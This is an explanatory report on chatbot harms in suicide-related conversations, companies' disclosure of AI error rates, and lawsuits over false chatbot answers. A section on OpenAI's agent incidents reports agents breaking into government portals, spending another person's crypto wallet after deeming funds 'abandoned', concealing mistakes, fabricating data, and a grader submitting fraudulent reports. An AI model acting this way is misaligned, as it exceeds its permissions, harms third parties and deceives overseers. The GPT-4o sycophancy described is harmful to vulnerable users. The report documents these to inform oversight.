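Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, had a chatbot that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

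The researchers first searched the databases to find a minimum number of cases. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. One entry can cover many cases, and a language model's count of the cases of harm was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries produced nearly all of this increase. One was about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so the apparent rise came partly from the company publishing a figure. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

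No authoritative source counts these conversations, so the main estimates are Tier 2. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US chatbot users grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of successive default models, which gave about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

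| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating", with medium confidence. (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is close to the correct one.)

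To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from those ranges. The result was "mitigating" in 58.6 per cent of draws, "unclassifiable" in 31.6 per cent and "escalating" in 9.8 per cent. The simulation treats a draw as unclassifiable if the trend is flat, meaning it changes by less than about 5 per cent. With the stated ranges, that rule alone should make only about 4 per cent of draws unclassifiable, so the classifier probably applies a further test to weak trends.

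The conclusion depends on the assumed failure rates more than these percentages suggest. If the 0.15 per cent were wrong by the same factor in both years, exposure and harm would change together and the trajectory would stay the same. The fall in harm per exposure therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If the true rates were all ten times lower, the trajectory would still be "mitigating", but there would have been 400,000 harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million.

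A comparison by clinicians also supports the direction of the trend. They rated 630 responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI organised this comparison too, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the company's three mental health categories.

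The trend may also be worse for some users than the average. Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot and every age group, although most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. Character.AI, a chatbot service popular with teenagers, lets users talk to invented personalities. It grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025, and its responses may have improved less than ChatGPT's, or not at all.

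### How many people OpenAI's figures imply

OpenAI's figures also allow a simpler calculation for ChatGPT alone. In October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania:

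800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people a week

800 million × 0.07% = 560,000 people a week

Some people belong to both groups, so adding the totals would count them twice. The totals count people who could have received a bad answer, though most may have received a good one. The number harmed by a reply depends on a failure rate that OpenAI did not publish for ordinary conversations.

| Assumed share who receive an unsafe reply | Of 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning | Of 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania |
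|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 560 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 5,600 |
| 9% | 108,000 | 50,400 |
| 23% | 276,000 | 128,800 |

The two higher rates come from OpenAI's difficult test on suicide and self-harm, in which the October version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91 per cent of the time and the previous version 77 per cent. ABC7 News misreported the October version's 9 per cent failure rate as how often ChatGPT fails to direct people to help. The test covers more than referrals to a helpline, and its results are a poor guide to typical conversations.

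OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on a different set of difficult tests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The October model failed 6.7 per cent of the tests labelled self-harm intent and 11 per cent of those labelled self-harm instructions. If 1.2 million people each received one reply, these rates would give about 80,000 to 132,000 unsafe replies a week, but the rates have the same weakness as the 9 per cent figure.

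OpenAI did publish a result from real conversations, but it gave only a relative change, an estimated 65 per cent drop in the rate of responses that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. That could mean a fall from 10 to 3.5 per cent, which would leave 42,000 of the 1.2 million people receiving a substandard reply each week, or a fall from 1 to 0.35 per cent, which would leave 4,200. OpenAI presumably had estimates of the rates before and after the change when it calculated the reduction, and publishing them would have settled much of the question.

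Even a measured rate would need a clear denominator, such as replies or people. If 1 per cent of replies are unsafe and failures are independent, the chance that a person who receives 20 replies gets at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. That would be about 218,000 people a week, compared with 12,000 if the 1 per cent were a share of people. If failures cluster in a few very long conversations, fewer people would be affected, but each would receive many unsafe replies.

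The number of people exposed is also uncertain. OpenAI says these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. Its standard for a good response is also demanding, so a reply can fail to meet it without encouraging self-harm.

### Newer figures

ChatGPT has grown since October 2025. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported more than a billion monthly users in June 2026. OpenAI's percentages apply to weekly users, and a monthly total is larger because it includes occasional visitors. If the share had not changed, the first group would number 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users that Morrin and colleagues cite.

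OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, mostly covers how long they use ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, and users paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder. These figures do not measure unsafe replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other missing numbers, including how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

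Competitors have published little comparable data. As of May 2026, Google had not released the share of Gemini users who have such conversations, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Anthropic says it uses automated systems to identify users who may be expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and Claude shows them a banner with local helplines. The company has also studied requests for personal guidance, using conversations from about 639,000 Claude users in March and April 2026. It found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. This finding is relevant to dangerous answers, but it does not show how many people in a crisis received one.

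## Whether companies have understated their chatbots' errors

OpenAI has not published the rates behind its 65 per cent drop in substandard replies about suicide and self-harm. A company might withhold such rates because they look bad or because it doubts its measurements. To tell which, an outsider needs evidence of what the company knew, what it said at the time, and what independent tests or later documents showed. In most disputes over chatbot errors, at least one of these kinds of evidence is missing.

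### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that reads patients' electronic records and drafts summaries for medical staff. The software is not a chatbot, but it uses the same kind of model. Texas's dispute with the company is a rare case of a government challenging an advertised hallucination rate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

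Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, announced a settlement in September 2024. In the press release, his office first accused Pieces of making deceptive claims, but then described the figures as "likely inaccurate" and said they "may have deceived" hospitals. It did not give a corrected rate.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The company paid no penalty. *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, by Fox, explains that Pieces agreed to tell hospital staff how far they should rely on the software and, unless it hires an independent auditor, to define the measure behind any future accuracy claim and how it is calculated. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if Pieces asks.

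Establishing a rate as low as the one Pieces advertised takes a lot of evidence. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support "less than 1 per 100,000", they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check. But if a clinician took two minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the work would take 10,000 hours. Software could do it faster, but any errors it missed would make the rate look lower than it was.

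It is also unclear whether the advertised rate is one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 statements. If it is per summary, the 5.4 million summaries contained fewer than 54. If it is per statement, and an average summary contained 20 statements, there could have been almost 1,080. The total would also depend on which errors Pieces classed as severe.

Nobody has published an independent measurement of the software or internal records that contradict the advertisement. The settlement is some evidence that Pieces did not explain its figure well enough for hospitals to judge it. It is much weaker evidence that the figure was false, and it does not establish that Pieces knew of a higher figure.

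### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Outside researchers compared marketing claims for legal research tools with the tools' answers in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024). In 2023, Casetext advertised a method as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said its method would avoid them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. All three relied on retrieval from collections of legal documents.

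The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. That was less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, so retrieval had reduced errors. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering or damaging measure after seeing the results. They didn't report a rate for Casetext's own product, so their figures don't directly test the boldest of the three claims.

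LexisNexis had worded its promise more narrowly than the others. A tool could keep a promise of real citations, with working links to real cases, and still misstate what the courts decided. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement may reasonably expect the answer to be right too, and wouldn't learn from the advertisement that checking the link is not enough.

This is good evidence that the marketing gave too favourable an impression, but not that the companies knew their error rates, because their systems were closed to outsiders and no internal test results have come out. A marketing team could have seen that retrieval reduced errors and wrongly assumed that it eliminated them. The company would then have made a confident claim without testing it, which is a serious fault in a product for lawyers but different from hiding a bad result.

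### Google's replies about AI Overviews

In May 2024, after Google's AI Overviews recommended eating rocks, the company's head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged in a blog post that some odd and inaccurate Overviews had appeared. She described changes meant to prevent more, and wrote that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview.

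Google's figure counts breaches of its policy on harmful content, not factual errors. It would not include an Overview that gives the wrong year for the opening of Bob Marley's museum. In Oumi's test of February 2026, Overviews answered 9 per cent of the questions wrongly, which would be 630,000 errors in 7 million answers. The real gap is probably smaller, because Oumi's questions were harder than ordinary searches and Google had changed its model since 2024. Still, anyone who took Google's figure for an error rate would have been badly misled, even if the figure was correct.

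Google's claim that Overviews "generally don't hallucinate" in the way other language models do is harder to test. Google could reply that "generally" allows for the 11 per cent of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported, or that misreading a web page is different from inventing a fact. Both replies have some merit, but accepting them would make the claim compatible with almost any error rate.

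Google's objection to Oumi's choice of questions had some merit, but Google is also the company best placed to produce a more representative error rate. It could take a random sample of real searches, have people check the Overviews, and publish the share that were wrong. Criticising an outside test without offering a better figure does not amount to hiding one, but it leaves users no better informed about how often to expect an error.

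### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published more about its failure with GPT-4o than any outsider could have found out. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to the model, which then powered ChatGPT. A week later, the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

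OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and how recent its training data were. It had also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the model's main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. This was a poor check for sycophancy, because users' preference for agreeable answers, which had helped distort the training, also improved the test results. OpenAI's automated tests also had good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

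Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something had gone wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

The programmer Willison called OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good postmortem, the kind of report engineers write after a system fails. In the longer account, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little about what was different. It also disclosed that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, rather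 than to block a release. Before May 2025, then, a worse hallucination score would not normally have stopped the release of a new version of ChatGPT.

It is less certain that OpenAI's account was complete. The company wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. According to the later news investigation carried by Khaleej Times, which was based on interviews with employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. By the same account, the version had done well in tests partly because users were more likely to return to it each day. If so, OpenAI had a more specific warning than a vague feeling among testers, and a commercial reason to discount it.

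OpenAI said it had underestimated how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it did not mention the strange emails its executives had received from users since March. Those emails predate the update, so they could not have revealed its particular fault, though they did suggest that some users were vulnerable to a model that agreed with them.

The case against OpenAI is therefore strongest for the days of the release, when it shipped a model that some of its experts doubted and told users almost nothing about the change. Its conduct afterwards does not suggest concealment. It withdrew the update within days, named the likely causes and promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It also promised to list known limitations when it made smaller updates. But it did not say how many people had received harmful advice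 from the update, though about 500 million people used ChatGPT that week.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A company can also undercount dangerous answers by telling its staff to accept them. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules on which outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. One passage allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

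Anyone who graded conversations by that rule would have passed an answer that most parents would consider dangerous. If Meta had then calculated the share of conversations that broke its rules, the result would have been too low, even if it had counted honestly. No such figure has become public, and it is impossible to tell from the rules alone how often the chatbots behaved this way.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors, and that Meta had removed them. He acknowledged the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta declined to provide the revised rules, and Stone said it had not changed some of the other passages Reuters had raised.

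Two details make a simple mistake less likely. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, although people who approve a large document may miss mistakes because they don't read every example. The rules also prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had apparently thought about where to set the limit and had set it in the wrong place.

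Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. A letter to the company published by Senator Markey's office emphasizes this timing, with some reason. If the examples really contradicted Meta's policies, the company should have caught them in its own reviews before a reporter did.

Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general suggest that Meta's managers had argued about these risks long before. In a February 2024 summary, an employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted fewer restrictions on AI companions than the safety teams had proposed, although he supported blocking sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* notes that Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages. In March, another employee wrote that staff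 had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that managers had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned that sexual conversations could become the main way teenagers used the companions.

Stone rejected the allegations and accused New Mexico of using documents selectively. He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users, according to a news report on LexisNexis's website. The messages are second-hand accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, so they are better evidence that Meta's staff had recognised the danger than of his exact position.

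To show that Meta understated the danger, a critic would also need a public statement by the company that these documents contradict. Stone's description of the policy may be one. Meta's stated policy prohibited sexualised role play with minors, while the rules its trainers worked from allowed romantic conversations with children. A parent who relied on the stated policy would have had a false picture of what Meta had instructed its chatbots to do.

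### Unfavourable results in system cards

Companies also publish embarrassing results. In April 2025 OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, limits and risks. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33 per cent of the time, about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. The smaller o4-mini did so 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones.

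The press seized on the numbers, as OpenAI could have predicted. The company could have left out the test or reported only o3's accuracy, which had improved, and a company determined to hide its models' hallucinations would have done so. OpenAI's later addendum to the GPT-5 card, which reports failure rates on self-harm, is also evidence against a general charge of concealment.

Results are harder to track from one system card to the next. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave the most prominence to a new measure, how often the model's answers to real ChatGPT prompts contained a major factual error.

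| Card | Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hallucinations on PersonQA | o1: 16% | o3: 33% |
| August 2025 | Answers to real prompts with a major factual error | o3: 22% | GPT-5, reasoning version: 4.8% |

Between the newer models in each row, the error rate falls from 33 to 4.8 per cent, but part of that fall comes from the change of test, because o3 scored 33 per cent on the old measure and 22 per cent on the new one. OpenAI made this visible by testing both models the same way, which is good practice. The new measure was also closer to everyday use, with web search switched on.

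But a company that picks a new main test for each model can choose one on which that model does well. OpenAI also kept reporting results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on which GPT-5 without web search improved much less over o3. OpenAI did not conceal this smaller improvement, since both results were in the system card, but a customer who read only the announcement would have learned only of the larger one. The simplest protection is for companies to keep reporting results on an old test for several models after introducing a new one, as a statistics office does when it changes how it measures inflation.

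### OpenAI's agent incidents

Since September 2026 OpenAI has also published reports of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that can act on their own, for example by browsing websites or running code. On 16 September it released six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

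Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published 19 incidents by 16 October, and that two of the latest four were marked "critical". In one, an agent got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent being tested found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, then the argument that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

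Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June. OpenAI did not learn of three of the latest four until August or September because its monitoring failed, so it could not have disclosed them earlier. The monitoring failed partly because OpenAI relies on other models to grade its agents' work. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. A company that measures a chatbot's errors with an unreliable grader could unintentionally publish an error rate that is too low.

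These reports are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes publish embarrassing events before outsiders discover them, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots. The first six cases included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, but all six happened during training or testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. An ordinary false answer to a customer about a drug or a loan fits none of these categories.

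#### The late notice to Australia

OpenAI was slow to act on one of the June incidents even after it knew about it. An internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of old training and testing runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from emails and messages released in the Australian parliament.

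There is no sign that OpenAI's staff knew about the breach during the first 54 days, but for the next 29 they knew and did not tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Wanting to finish the investigation is a plausible reason for a delay of a few days, but a less convincing one for four weeks, during which somebody else could have used the same weakness in the portal.

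OpenAI also reported the breach in an odd way. It emailed a public inbox for tips about security flaws, which staff checked once a day, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". In the email, OpenAI did admit that one of its models had used the flaw to read internal files and create a small test file on the server, and it offered a briefing. But a government might expect a company to telephone someone senior after the company's agent had broken into the government's systems. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier that month.

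According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Marles called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and nobody's personal medical records. The government caused some of the later delay. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. The agency does not seem to have noticed the intrusion on its own, so it might never have found out without OpenAI's late email.

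OpenAI apologised on 28 September for both the access and its response, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI reported the breach voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep it secret. But the episode shows the weakness of letting a company decide when to disclose. OpenAI decided how much it needed to know before telling Australia, and its decision suited OpenAI better than it suited the agency with the faulty server.

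### What companies publish about harm after release

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a broader comparison than individual cases, which can make the whole industry look secretive or candid depending on which ones a writer picks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on whether they adequately disclose each of 100 pieces of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and the average fell to about 41, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

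The drop overstates how much companies changed their behaviour. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, and they had added four companies that scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged about 49:

(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

Leaving out the newcomers therefore removes roughly half of the fall in the average, and the stricter indicators account for some of the rest. Regardless of the scoring, companies did become less willing to report on their own practices. Only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

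Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but were much more secretive about how people used the models after release and what effect this had. Those two subjects were among the most opaque in the index, along with training data and computing power. A company can therefore publish a long system card without the public knowing how many of its users have come to harm.

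A newer review reached a similar conclusion. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, examined more than 150 documents covering 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading companies had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress. The exception was child sexual abuse material, which companies do report. Partnership on AI also found that companies were keener to collect feedback about security than about wider safety problems.

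This pattern has both an innocent and a suspicious explanation. A company can test a chatbot before release on a fixed set of questions, but to count injuries it must find out what users did after they closed the chat. Security flaws also threaten the company itself, which gives it a reason to ask about them. But OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so a company can measure some of what happens after release when it chooses to. Neither the index nor the newer review can show whether the companies that publish no such figures have them or have never calculated them.

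### Whether "can make mistakes" notices inform users

Companies accused of overstating their chatbots' accuracy often point out that they warn users. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, and other chatbots carry similar notices. The warning is true, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

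Experiments suggest that warnings change behaviour, though not always for the better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer difficult logic questions and estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing a language model's advice. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, and others saw it with uncertain parts highlighted or in a less direct form. These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, so they generally did not become better at judging when to follow it.

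Expressing doubt in the answer itself may work better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers overall. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

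Both experiments were short, and participants were seeing the warnings for the first time. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has seen its notice hundreds of times and may no longer read it, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary use. A warning can also fail when the stakes are obvious. The man in China had seen explicit warnings before he ate the poisonous mushroom that Doubao misidentified.

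A notice of this kind also doesn't show how often errors happen or on which topics. The same words would be accurate for a chatbot that is wrong once in 10,000 answers and for one that is wrong once in three. Texas required Pieces to explain how it calculated its error rate and how its summaries could cause harm. A chatbot company could similarly measure its error rates by topic and warn users, for example, that its answers about drug doses are wrong more often than its answers about symptoms.

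## Claims by people harmed by a chatbot's answer

People harmed by a chatbot's answer mostly have to rely on laws that predate chatbots. Each kind of claim requires different proof, so the same false answer can be enough for one claim but not for another. Warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped OpenAI win in a Georgia court, but Google lost in Munich despite arguing that users know not to trust AI answers blindly.

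### A refund promised by Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

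In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Moffatt proved the claim with a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, some emails and the ticket prices.

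Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless, even though the airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked.

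The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (It made two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour. Its own figures for fares, charges and taxes give $670.88.)

Moffatt was buying a ticket from Air Canada, the company whose policy the chatbot described, so the duty of care and reliance were easy to prove. Someone who got the same wrong answer from ChatGPT would have a harder case against OpenAI, which doesn't set Air Canada's fares and warns users to check important information. The claim fails if the user didn't believe the answer or lost nothing by relying on it.

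### False accusations

In the United States, someone suing for defamation must generally prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at least careless about whether it was true. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in what was apparently the first chatbot defamation lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely replied that the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.

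*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons for rejecting Walters's claim, each of which would have been enough on its own. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. It also found that Walters had not shown fault, since he gave no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to hallucinate, but the court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert in reply. He also admitted that he had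 suffered no actual damage.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. But he points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, no such claim against a chatbot company can succeed. He also notes that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. A private person who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's accusation could more easily show that someone believed it and that it caused harm. They would still need to show that the company had been careless, and most of the evidence for that would be inside the company.

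#### Google's liability in Germany

In a similar dispute, a Munich regional court barred Google on 28 May 2026 from repeating a series of false claims about two related publishing companies in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The Overview for that search began with "Yes", described dubious business practices and advised readers what to do about them. It had confused the publishers with other businesses, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those businesses.

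The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and should be liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. The court held that an Overview is Google's own statement, because the AI composes an answer in its own words and, in this case, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The EU's protection for companies that host other people's content therefore did not apply. Google could have checked the answer against the linked pages. The court added that if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because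 the websites had not made the disputed statements.

The court also rejected the argument that users can follow the links. It compared an Overview to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful by itself even if the reader could learn more from the article. It also reasoned that an Overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The results in Georgia and Munich differed partly because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters sought damages, so he had to prove fault. The publishers sought an order to stop, which does not require fault under German law. The facts also differed. Riehl had received repeated warnings and did not believe ChatGPT, whereas the Munich court found nothing in the Overview's text to suggest that it might be unreliable.

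The publishers received no compensation, though Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The court rejected their claims over two statements. One did not appear in either Overview. The other linked the publishers to a debt-collection business. The court did not consider that statement damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

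Google said it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). The article points out that Google could remove Overviews from its German search page, but a chatbot company could not remove AI answers without removing its whole product. This may overstate the threat to chatbot companies, since the order covers particular claims about particular companies. But complying is harder than deleting a web page, because a model can produce the same accusation in new words.

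A court in Aachen has since issued an interim order against Google over AI Mode, its conversational search feature. Schebitz (2026) reports in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* that AI Mode described a former hospital director as a convicted sex offender who had harassed his secretary. The director had never faced criminal charges. The AI had apparently attached his name to stories about another former senior employee of the same hospital, and the newspaper articles it cited did not name the director.

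### Careless service: two Chinese cases

In June 2025 a user in China asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus inaccurately, maintained that the description was correct and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. When the user showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan. Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, identifies the user as a student, but a Workers' Daily article reposted by 中财网 as *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) identifies the user as a relative of an exam candidate.

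The court dismissed the claim, for reasons set out in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026). A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make a promise for itself or for the company. The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated, and ordinary business practice gave the user no good reason to rely on the offer. Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, was explaining the airline's own refund policy to a customer on the airline's website.

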